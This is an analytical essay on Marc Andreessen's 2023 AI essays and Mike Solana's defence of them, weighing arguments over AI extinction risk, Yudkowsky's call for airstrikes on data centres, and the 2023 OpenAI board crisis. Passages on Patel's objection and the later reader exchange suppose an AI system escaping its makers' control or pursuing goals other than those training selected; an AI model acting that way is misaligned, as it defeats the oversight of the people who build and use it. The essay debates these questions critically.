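# Mike Solana and Marc Andreessen's techno-optimism on AI

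## Andreessen's two essays and Mike Solana's place in the debate

Techno-optimism is the view that technology, driven by free markets, is the main source of human progress and that societies should speed it up. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, argued for it in two essays from 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on artificial intelligence, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on technology and markets in general. Mike Solana, who runs the media company Pirate Wires, defended Andreessen's techno-optimism that year and shares his view that fear of an AI catastrophe works like a cult. But Solana has also written that AI carries real risk and concentrates power, and he has complained that techno-optimists don't describe the future they want.

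Solana is a commentator and the chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel founded. In 2020, with money from Founders Fund and Thiel, he started Pirate Wires, a newsletter on technology, politics and culture that now has more than 100,000 subscribers. Solana says it is fully independent. Trae Stephens, a colleague at the fund, has called it techno-optimistic and likened reading it to being inside Solana's brain. Founders Fund invests in AI companies, so Solana's employer gains if the industry grows. But he was criticizing fear of technology before the AI boom, in a 2014 Wired article that told authors to stop writing dystopian science fiction because it makes everyone afraid.

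Andreessen's stake is larger and easier to count. He co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures TIME took from The Information. In a transcript on Versolexis, the interviewer Harry Stebbings says the firm manages over $90 billion. Andreessen also has political access. After the November 2024 election, he spent half his time at Mar-a-Lago advising Donald Trump, according to his interviewer at the Hoover Institution. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are relevant because he uses other people's pay as evidence in his own arguments.

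### The June essay

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words, on 6 June 2023. He told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, as Rachel Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023).

Andreessen writes that human intelligence improves almost every outcome that social scientists measure, from income and health to how well people bring up their children. He argues that AI will improve these outcomes further by augmenting that intelligence. He promises an endlessly patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every adult, including scientists and heads of government. He also predicts faster growth and new medicines, and expects wars to kill fewer people because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible decisions. The humanities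 scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, objects that human intelligence also built the weapons, and that governments at war often kill on purpose rather than for lack of information. That seems right. More intelligence increases people's capacity to do harm as well as good, and Andreessen considers only the good uses in this part of the essay.

He then takes up five fears in turn:

1. AI will kill us all. It has no goals, he answers, so it cannot decide to.
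2. AI will ruin society with hateful or false output. He thinks the people who want to police that output are the greater danger.
3. AI will take all the jobs. Higher productivity, he replies, lowers prices and creates demand for new work.
4. AI will cause crippling inequality. Its makers profit most, he says, by selling it to everyone.
5. AI will help bad people do bad things. This fear he accepts, and he would meet it with existing criminal law and with AI as a defensive tool.

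He adds a sixth risk, that China achieves global dominance in AI, and ranks it above the rest. He therefore argues that big companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can, that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers, and that governments should work with private firms on defence and on beating China.

In the second item, Andreessen uses "alignment" to mean the policing of speech, and he presents it as a newer label that displaced "AI safety". Most researchers use the word to mean making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. His account of the field is misleading, since researchers who worried about extinction had used "alignment" for their own problem for years.

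### The moral panic

Before answering fears about AI, Andreessen explains why they are so common. He writes that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, a wave of public fear out of proportion to the danger. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old newspaper articles warning about new technologies. Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die*, an essay supporting Andreessen's argument, mentions the archive's warnings about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel. The archive already covers AI too, and Andreessen links to its piece presenting the mathematician Norbert Wiener as the original AI "doomer", a mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity.

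If most past alarms about new machines were false, a person who hears a new one and knows nothing else should assume it is probably false too. Specific evidence about AI can change that estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in fifty turns out right, and that the evidence about AI is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not. The odds that the AI alarm is right start at 1 to 49 and become 10 to 49, a chance of about 17 per cent. Nobody has measured either the share of alarms that turn out right or the strength of the evidence about AI, and the history of past alarms can help estimate only the first. Where the danger is extinction, even the original 2 per cent chance would be a reason to keep investigating.

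The Pessimists Archive also cannot supply a rate of false alarms, because it collects alarms that look funny in hindsight. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and if so, where in the archive those people are. One such person was the physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, as it did. And if an earlier alarm about extinction had been right, nobody would be alive to record it. Wiener's warnings cannot yet be counted as right or wrong, because the machines that worried him did not exist in his lifetime.

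Andreessen partly concedes this, granting that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. On his own terms, the panic argument explains how loudly people voice the fear but leaves open whether the fear is well founded.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen next divides the people who ask for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", the terms economists use when believers and profiteers want the same law. He illustrates the idea with American Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought drink was destroying society, while bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists truly believe the technology threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation shields them from start-ups and open-source rivals.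 He says the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Congress passed it after the financial crisis with the promise of taming banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

Andreessen's links show whom he counts as Baptists. One leads to a report on Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had just left Google to warn about AI. Another leads to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on reasoning and AI gave rise to the rationalists, a community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. The rationalists overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Part of EA treats AI as a leading existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Andreessen has these circles in mind when he writes that "AI risk" has become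 a cult.

The argument has force as a warning about regulation. Large firms do sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and a clumsy safety law could entrench a handful of companies. But the argument has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen more or less says so when he writes that the capture happens "even when the Baptists are right", and he promises to consider the arguments on their merits. He then returns to motives, writing that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them. His link for the universities leads to a Stanford project that, as Jacobs points out, found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

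The test of pay also applies to Andreessen, whose plan would leave the start-ups that a16z funds unrestricted. If a think tank salary is a reason to discount a warning, a portfolio of AI companies is at least as strong a reason to discount a reassurance. It seems better to discount neither and look at the reasoning.

### Whether AI can want anything

Andreessen's case therefore depends mostly on his answer to the first fear, that AI might decide to kill humanity. He calls this a category error, meaning that it credits something with a property that things of its kind cannot have. His reasoning is roughly that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to. AI has no such history; it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI wants nothing and so cannot decide to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can.

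Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, answered a week later, on 13 June, with *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. His main objection is in the subtitle: "The claim that you will completely control any system you build is obviously false". He adds that a hacker like Andreessen should know that. His examples were Chernobyl, whose builders did not want a meltdown, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose biologists did not want to release a deadly pandemic. Readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site later disputed these examples. The second assumes that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is still contested, but Chernobyl is enough to show that a powerful system can do harm without malice, or wants of any kind, when its makers do not fully understand it.

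The second-to-last step in Andreessen's reasoning, from "no evolution" to "no goals", is also shaky. Evolution is one process that produces things with goals, and training may be another. One of Patel's readers put this too strongly, arguing that a language model has a goal because developers train it to minimise a loss function (a measure of its errors). But a trained model may not pursue what training selected for, just as evolution selected people for having children and people invented contraception. Still, a chess program can beat its opponent whether or not we say it wants to win.

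Andreessen also complains that the doomers' position is unscientific, and asks what its testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. The demand is fair, but it conflicts with his claim that their fear is a category error. If the fear is a confusion about what kind of thing AI is, no experiment could test it. A fear that can be tested is an ordinary empirical question, and by 2026 the evidence included developers' own tests of how their models behave.

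The better defence of Andreessen came from a reader in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments, who argued that the law should rest on firm evidence. Nuclear weapons exist and viruses are known to spread out of control, the reader said, but people have only imagined a program escaping its makers. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It also concerns when to legislate, and falls well short of showing that the danger is impossible, as calling the fear a category error would imply.

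Other readers attacked Patel's premise that AI is "potentially more powerful than any human". One said that Andreessen promises only to augment people. Another denied that language models would ever grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. But the premise is close to Andreessen's own. He expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach other stars, and he calls it the likely "control layer for everything in the world". The failures of such a powerful technology would be large, so Andreessen cannot easily claim the power while dismissing the danger. This is the central disagreement between him and Patel.

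Chernobyl, one of Patel's examples, forced people out of a region but did not cause human extinction. Arguing from such an accident to extinction requires further premises about how capable AI becomes and whether people could still correct it once something went wrong.

Andreessen came closest to an answer in an exchange with the writer Sam Harris, who raised a similar objection. According to Summify's automated summary, Harris argued that a competent system without malice could still be dangerous if its aims diverged from ours, and Andreessen held that AI is a tool with no desires or drive for self-preservation. This repeats his category-error argument without answering Patel's point.

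### The manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,200 words long, mostly in very short paragraphs that begin "We believe", and only a small part of it is about AI. Andreessen starts from the belief that everything good follows from growth. He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can last, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits.

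Andreessen argues that free markets are the best way to produce it, because prices convey what buyers and sellers know and no central planner can know all of that. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it generates, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropy at a ratio of fifty to one. Nordhaus's figure describes how the gains are divided but does not subtract harm to people outside the transaction, which is the point in dispute with AI.

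Andreessen argues that technology and markets together form the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and that people should deliberately speed up its upward spiral. This is the language of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, prominent from 2023, that wants technology and AI developed as fast as possible. The first two names on Andreessen's closing list of "patron saints", ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, are pseudonymous e/acc accounts. The movement's opponents, who want AI development slowed, are called "decels", a hostile term short for "decelerationists".

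The manifesto's harshest line is about such people. Andreessen writes that AI can prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so slowing it costs lives, and that letting people die whom a blocked AI would have saved is "a form of murder". He is right that delay can cost lives. If a treatment works, a year's delay has victims, even if nobody can name them. But "murder" implies an intent to kill that almost no one who favours caution has. The argument also leaves out deaths from haste. If deaths from delay count, those do too, and somebody then has to estimate how likely each is, which the category error argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

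Andreessen then lists his enemies. He says they are bad ideas, not bad people, although he goes on to diagnose the people "captured" by them as sick with resentment. He describes a six-decade campaign of demoralisation under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the technology industry's term for the moderation of harmful content and conduct. His other enemies include stagnation, central planning, monopolies, the credentialed expert and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. Fortune (2023) read the whole essay as a political-economic tract.

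In his June essay, Andreessen argued, if briskly, that the claim of existential risk was false. In October he listed existential risk as one of many names for hostility to technology and to life, and offered no new argument about it. He also went from describing AI as a computer program like any other to calling it "literally making sand think" and placing humanity on the edge of an "intelligence takeoff".

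Andreessen has kept to his main position since. Robert Wright reports in Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* that he called AI "hyperdemocratizing" in late 2025. According to a16z's summary of his conversation with Joe Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), he expects AI's long-term impact to be overwhelmingly positive. He now sounds more cautious about speed. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks both utopians and doomers expect faster change than a messy world of eight billion people will allow.

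## Solana's defence of the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Solana defended the manifesto in "Merchants of Progress", the opening item of a Pirate Wires column on the technology industry. He wrote it a week after the manifesto came out. In it, he calls Andreessen's essay the talk of "last week" and reports as recent news that California had stopped Cruise from running driverless cars, which happened on 24 October 2023.

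Solana does not mention Andreessen's June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, and is not known to have discussed it in any article, post or interview. Some of his views resemble those in the essay, but that does not mean he promoted it.

### Why journalists were angry, according to Solana

Solana sums up the manifesto as the view that technology is good and the future will be good, and he asks why this made journalists so angry. He took his title from Wired, which he says called Andreessen a "merchant of progress" in a long article sympathetic to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He also quotes Gizmodo comparing the manifesto to the Unabomber's, and TechCrunch asking when Andreessen had last talked to a poor person.

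Solana argues that no other trade press treats its own industry this way. Variety would not attack a film producer for passionately defending movies, and the Wall Street Journal would not call for an end to markets. He also thinks no one should be surprised by optimism from an investor who has spent years publicly advocating for crypto and AI. He attributes the anger partly to journalists losing their hold on Twitter when Elon Musk bought it, and says they see Andreessen as an apostate for supporting Musk's looser rules on speech. Solana also cites Andreessen's rejection of ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies. He thinks Andreessen's worst offence in their eyes is saying that technology reduces poverty, which socialists in the press cannot bear to hear.

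The comparison with Variety makes the manifesto seem more reasonable than it is. A closer parallel would be a producer who listed on-set safety among the enemies of cinema and called anyone who delayed a film a murderer, and Variety would probably criticize that producer. Several of the outlets Solana names, such as the Financial Times and the Washington Post, are not trade papers. The Wall Street Journal exposed the blood-testing company Theranos in 2015 without turning against markets.

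Solana is right that an investor's optimism should surprise nobody, but if investors in AI would praise it whether or not it was good for the world, the public learns little from their praise. TIME also found it unsurprising that Andreessen was selling a future he had invested heavily in, but meant this as a criticism. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* adds that he wants markets alone to decide how people use technology, which favours venture capitalists. The NBC reporter Ben Collins pointed out that Andreessen's firm had recently moved into military technology, according to VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety*. Solana's only reply is that venture capitalists might earnestly believe in what they fund. They probably do, but they can still misjudge the risks of what they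 own.

Quarrels over Twitter may explain some of the tone. The writer at 404 Media included a screenshot of Andreessen's account and noted that Andreessen had blocked them. But Solana gives no evidence that Twitter changed anyone's opinion of the manifesto, and his explanation does not fit critics who liked its general idea. David Meyer (2023) objected to the manifesto in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, though he told Fortune's readers that he was "all for techno-optimism" and craved the abundance Andreessen described.

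Solana's claim about Wired is better supported. He says the magazine used to make Andreessen's argument in almost every issue, and Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes its co-founder Louis Rossetto and its first executive editor, Kevin Kelly. downes.ca's *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* accepts this ancestry but holds that the old Wired ideology, which had the end of the Cold War in its favour, has aged badly. If so, Wired may have dropped the argument because of what happened in the following decades. The same essay asks who is to blame if the public has turned against men who sit on the boards of trillion-dollar companies and whose peers own media companies. Solana blames journalists and does not consider whether the companies did anything to earn the hostility.

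Three years earlier, in Works in Progress' *Mike Solana on tech and its critics* (2020), he had already urged people in technology to defend one another when the press attacks them in bad faith, and complained that other chief executives avoided getting involved when journalists attacked Mark Zuckerberg. He also accepted criticism from inside the industry where it was deserved, and gave Google's work on a censored search engine for China as an example. Pirate Wires also regularly publishes attacks on perceived opponents of the industry. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024) lists diversity activists at Google and the chief executive of NPR, the American public radio network, among the targets. "Merchants of Progress" can therefore be read as partly an act of loyalty, which helps explain why Solana passes over the manifesto's weak points.

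### What he endorsed

Most of the article attacks journalists. Solana briefly praises Andreessen himself, for "great work" in his public fights and for his exuberance. He also endorses a few of the manifesto's claims, namely that technology will make the future better, that it reduces poverty, that ESG is nonsense and that America should build nuclear power plants.

Solana's evidence on poverty is that even homeless people now carry the world's knowledge in their pockets. Andreessen makes a similar point when he writes that rich and poor use the same smartphone and the same chatbot. Industrial technology did make most people much richer, but a phone is weak evidence of this because a person can own one and still have nowhere to sleep. Brian Merchant, who wrote a book about the Luddites, told 404 Media that they were protesting against uses of machinery that forced them into factories to compete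 for lower and lower wages. A technology can enrich a country over a century while ruining particular workers, and Solana does not discuss those workers.

The only claim about AI that Solana endorses is that it is good, and he does so in a joke about critics who think it right-wing and violent to favour AI and nuclear power. He does not mention Andreessen's claims that AI is a universal problem solver, that an "intelligence takeoff" is near, or that slowing AI is a form of murder, nor that Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology and life. Solana was writing about the manifesto's reception and had no need to go through it line by line, so these omissions are not evidence that he agreed or disagreed with Andreessen on those points.

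Two shorter items in the same column also concern AI. The first reports that at least 535 news organisations had installed code to keep OpenAI and Google from training models on their content. Solana had not, and he imagined a future race of unpaid "Solana reporterbots", which he called a mixed bag. He was much fiercer in the second item, which blamed Cruise's troubles on a secretly union-led disinformation campaign. He wrote that in the main accident a human driver knocked a woman under a Cruise car and fled. He left out that the car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, and that the regulator said Cruise had not shown it footage of that part. "Risk management", another term on Andreessen's list, is meant to catch this sort of failure.

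### The objections he left unanswered

Critics objected most to the list of enemies and to the word "murder". Meyer argued that ideas such as sustainability, tech ethics and risk management need not stop anyone from pursuing Andreessen's goals. He thought they help a society choose its route, and that without them the ride would be "terrifying and possibly terminal". Solana addresses only ESG, and says that every successful person in business privately agrees with Andreessen about it. Even if true, this would not show that ESG is a bad idea, and it has no bearing on the rest of the list.

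On the murder claim, Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. In a sense people were, since a March 2023 open letter had asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, and such general models have medical uses. But Meyer also asked about the lives AI might end, and Solana does not answer that question.

Solana has a better case against the charge of fascism, but he does not make it. Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* based the charge on one of Andreessen's patron saints, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist Manifesto of 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist one of 1919. Solana does not mention Marinetti, as he would have had to do to answer the charge. Andreessen also paraphrases an older manifesto, which he does not name, in describing technology as "a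 violent assault on the forces of the unknown". So when Solana mocks critics for calling support for AI and nuclear power violent, he leaves out that Andreessen had used the word himself. Still, Marinetti is one of 56 patron saints, including the pacifist Bertrand Russell, and Andreessen defends free speech and liberal democracy in the manifesto. Choosing Marinetti was foolish, but it does not make the manifesto fascist.

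Some of the coverage was as careless as Solana says. Vice's writer claimed that effective accelerationists were behind a letter warning of an AI apocalypse, when they were the people most likely to mock such a letter.

Solana also writes that Andreessen's relationship with the journalist Kara Swisher soured after her outlet Recode attacked Andreessen's firm for urging caution in the early days of Covid-19. Solana tells this as a joke at Swisher's expense, but it does not help the case against alarm. Sceptics dismissed an early warning that turned out to be right, and Andreessen's account of moral panics has little room for such cases.

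### Two other supporters

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic policy, went much further than Solana. In his introduction to the November 2023 Faster, Please! podcast *My chat with Marc Andreessen on the need for techno-optimism*, he wrote that he had yet to find a sentence or even a word in the manifesto that he disagreed with, which, taken literally, means he did not disagree with the murder claim.

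The economics writer Noah Smith also endorsed the manifesto, then set out his own version in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. He separates two beliefs that Andreessen treats as one: that much useful technology remains to be discovered, and that new technology makes the world better. Smith holds both with reservations. He expects huge advances in autonomous drones, for example, but is not confident that powerful new weapons will improve human welfare. He also thinks that progress and its benefits depend on good policy.

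Smith would remove several entries from Andreessen's list of enemies. He points out that government money helped to create the internet and the mRNA vaccines, and that rich monopolies could afford the research behind the transistor and generative AI. He also defends bureaucracy, since a competent agency can approve a project faster than the courts can. On sustainability, he imagines a small band of people who live off fruit trees and learn to cook and eat the seeds. They eat better until the trees die out. Smith's preferred remedy is more technology, in this case planting some of the seeds, rather than going back to raw fruit. This seems right, but somebody has to notice in time that the trees are failing, and Andreessen's list may include the people who do that kind of work.

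His case against holding technology back is weaker for AI. Smith argues that inventors who refuse to build something lack faith in society's ability to use it well. That argument applies to surveillance cameras, which Americans and the Chinese state use very differently, but it doesn't address the fear that people could lose control of an AI system, because society could then no longer choose how to use it.

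Solana's tone is closer to Pethokoukis's, but he endorses far less of the manifesto. Unlike Smith, he offers no reservations, although he had complained about techno-optimists before.

### Frightening stories

The manifesto's claim that frightening stories breed fear of technology resembles an argument Solana had been making for nine years. His position in the 2014 Wired article "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi" was milder than the headline. According to the novelist David Brin's sympathetic discussion of the article in *Science Fiction and our Dreams of the Future* (2014), Solana accepted that some dire warnings do good and objected to their excess. For a session at the SXSW festival, *Science Fiction IRL And Our Road Map To Utopia*, he named AI and nuclear power among the technologies that lacked hopeful stories, and warned that without such stories "we may never build the future". He later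 made a podcast, *Anatomy of Next*, whose first season was meant to debunk science fiction about AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology. In 2018 Software Engineering Daily interviewed him about dystopian media, and the notes to the interview, *Technology Utopia with Michael Solana*, list *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* as examples.

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator. In the myth, Prometheus steals fire from the Greek gods for humanity and Zeus punishes him. Paige Hagy (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein, Oppenheimer*, explains the myth as a warning that people were never meant to have some technologies. But Oppenheimer does not belong in a list of myths, since he directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and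 people fear nuclear weapons because of what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

There is no sign that Andreessen took the idea from Solana, and Solana does not mention the line in "Merchants of Progress". The two also explain the frightening stories differently. Andreessen places them in a passage that begins "We are being lied to". In the Works in Progress interview, Solana said that screenwriters mostly meant no harm and wrote such stories because a plot needs people in danger, which is hard to arrange in a utopia. He added that humans probably evolved to imagine risks more vividly than rewards. If so, the stories may be as much a result of fear as a cause of it.

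Solana's own remarks also raise doubts about how much the stories matter. In 2014 he thought dystopias were making everyone afraid of technology. By 2020, after several more years of dystopian films and television, he was saying the average American loved Uber and hardly worried about Facebook. For SXSW, he credited science fiction with anticipating satellites, cloning and robots. (The satellite example is poor, since Arthur C. Clarke proposed communication satellites in a technical article, not a story.) If writers can foresee inventions, they can sometimes foresee dangers too, so a reader cannot dismiss a warning just because it first appeared in a novel.

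The New Atlantis ran a sarcastic response to demands that authors stop writing dystopias. It asked why an industry that had already won needed to extinguish dissent even in fiction. That criticism is unfair to Solana's milder point, because asking for more hopeful stories doesn't silence anyone. But such stories would not address the concerns of someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who came to fear AI after decades of building neural networks.

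## The claim that fear of AI is a cult

Andreessen has two explanations for people like Hinton, who fear a technology they helped build. In his June 2023 essay, he suggests that some of them play up the danger because it makes their own work sound important. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He thinks others have joined a cult.

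Andreessen writes that California has produced thousands of cults, a few of them deadly, and that everyone in the Bay Area can see that "AI risk" has become another. He calls it millenarian, meaning that its members expect a transformation of the world that a devoted few will bring about or survive. To show this, he copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts references to AI in brackets. In his version, the coming transformation is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that alone can change the world are bans, airstrikes on data centres and "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI".

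The definition fits the doomers less well than Andreessen thinks. It ends with a purified world in which believers are rewarded, and the only reward he can find for the doomers is that people would admit they had been right. Its opening fits him about as well as it fits them, since he also expects AI to change everything. An essay from the Social Science Research Council makes the same comparison and cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse. The list is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but most of those predictions came from religious traditions, and people can test an AI system in ways they could never test a prophecy. Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, still objects that shouting "cult" doesn't answer whether it will.

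### Solana's answer to Yudkowsky

In early April 2023, two months before Andreessen's essay, Solana wrote about "Bay Area zealots" and Yudkowsky's "cultish audience" in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He was answering an article Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March. Yudkowsky had refused to sign that month's open letter for a pause because he thought it asked for too little. He expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. So he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and the closure of the big computer clusters that run them. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

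Solana's cautious sense was that nobody should bomb a nuclear power to avert a speculative apocalypse, and he added, "what the hell is wrong with you?"

Solana thinks that fear of AI has become a way to signal intelligence. Because AI is the purest example of intelligence people can point to, he argues, anyone who fears it in public seems to have special insight into intelligence itself. For most of Yudkowsky's fans, he writes, "we're all going to die" roughly translates as "I'm one of the smart ones who gets it". He thinks thoughtful people in the industry didn't object to the call for airstrikes because doing so might have made them look stupid. He may well be right about some of them, but people show off with true beliefs as readily as with false ones, and mocking doomers also wins admirers in parts of the technology industry. Solana's explanation resembles Andreessen's use of von Neumann,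 except that Andreessen was describing people who build AI and Solana was mostly describing an audience.

Solana also doubts that the doomers mean what they say. He compares them to opponents of abortion, and asks why, if they thought a factory down the block was killing babies, they weren't planting pipe bombs. He says he believed only the few who did. Yudkowsky goes on podcasts and leaves the engineers down the street alone, so Solana concludes that Yudkowsky and most other doomers don't really believe in the apocalypse. He thinks this calls their prescriptions into question.

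This is the worst argument in the article. A person can believe that a catastrophe is coming and still think that murder is wrong, or that a bomb would not help. Destroying one laboratory would leave the others running, which is why Yudkowsky wanted governments to act together. By his own account, he had also spent twenty years looking for less drastic options, which shows more commitment to the belief than talking on a podcast does. Solana's test leaves no room for a sincere and peaceful doomer, because it implies that anyone who stays peaceful is pretending. Under the same test, any doomer who turns violent confirms that the belief is dangerous.

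His historical example is better, though it doesn't quite support him. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, argued that even a tiny chance of this was reason to stop. The work went on, Solana writes, and "now we have nuclear power". He leaves out that Hans Bethe and others calculated that such a reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, so it could not spread. Compton, by his own later account, had wanted the work to stop unless the physicists could rule the disaster out. They took an extreme fear seriously and checked it before carrying on. Nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, and Yudkowsky's complaint is largely that laboratories are carrying on without one.

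Solana concedes that there is "a great deal of risk" in AI, and says he had been writing this for about a year, which angered AI utopians. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people could not predict what a sufficiently advanced AGI would do. The criticism that it is dangerous and stupid to build something nobody understands "resonates" with him, and he wants much more transparency from the companies. But he rejects the certainty and the remedy. He writes that he might change his position and say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds" if someone showed him real evidence of an impending apocalypse.

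Andreessen made no such offer. He demanded a testable hypothesis while calling the whole fear a category error. Solana treats the danger as an open factual question on which he has not yet seen the evidence. His position is more reasonable, and later events can prove it wrong.

### A treaty or a call for violence

Solana ends with a warning: "Stop. You're going to get someone killed." By then Yudkowsky had already replied to critics who accused him of advocating violence, in notes of 30 and 31 March that now accompany copies of the TIME article. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the drawbacks of his proposal so that people could debate whether to accept them. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he thinks local laws that block new building are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting a city councillor who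 enforces them. He added that treating a call for a treaty as a call for violence "may even encourage actual terrorism".

Yudkowsky also denied proposing nuclear strikes. The airstrike would be conventional, and the nuclear risk would come from retaliation by the country whose data centre the allies had destroyed. Andreessen was therefore wrong to write of "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" more than two months later. Solana quoted the key sentences word for word, but he also wrote that Yudkowsky preferred a higher risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, and Yudkowsky wanted to stop the training of more powerful systems.

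Even with this reply, the proposal goes beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, because treaties normally bind only the states that sign them and Yudkowsky wanted to bomb states that had not. He admitted that this was extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. Solana was entitled to find it appalling. He was worried about unstable readers, and did not accuse Yudkowsky of planning an attack. The distinction between lawful and unlawful force may not restrain someone who believes that everyone is about to die.

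### The "decel cult" at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. At least 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and within five days he was back in charge. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, written that week, Solana blamed "a handful of decel cult members" for taking over the non-profit that controlled the company and trying to save the world from an imaginary demon.

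Some of Solana's evidence is solid. Two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Both advised a British centre on AI governance, and McCauley sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, a foundation central to the movement. None of OpenAI's directors held shares in the company. Solana infers that with no money at stake, they must have been seeking status among other effective altruists.

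But Solana also quotes OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who told staff that the board's decision to fire Altman had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication. Solana takes this as proof that the board was ridiculous, and jokes that it fired Altman for being a bad texter. He does not notice that if Lightcap was right, the board probably did not fire Altman out of fear of an AI apocalypse.

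Later accounts mostly concern trust. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that Altman had approached directors one by one about replacing Toner, and that some of them compared what he had told them and felt he had misrepresented their views to each other. A person familiar with Altman's side said that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate anyone. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the review found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

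Solana had wondered whether the other directors used the language of effective altruism to talk Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, into removing Altman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a later New Yorker investigation, makes this unlikely. Sutskever had sent secret memos to three fellow directors that autumn, after weeks of private talks about whether Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, were fit to run the company. Toner and McCauley needed Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo to remove Altman, and Solana shows no tie between either man and effective altruism.

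Solana was writing within days and could not have known most of this. Effective altruism played some part, since the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had been discussing how to end the company's associations with it. But he was unfair to call Toner crazy for reportedly saying that the company's destruction could fulfil the board's mission. The board had a legal duty to a charitable mission of benefiting humanity, so its directors had to consider letting the company collapse, even if that may have been a terrible way to serve the mission.

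Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that Saturday and reposted a thread in which another founder told "doomer people" that they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt", according to *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023).

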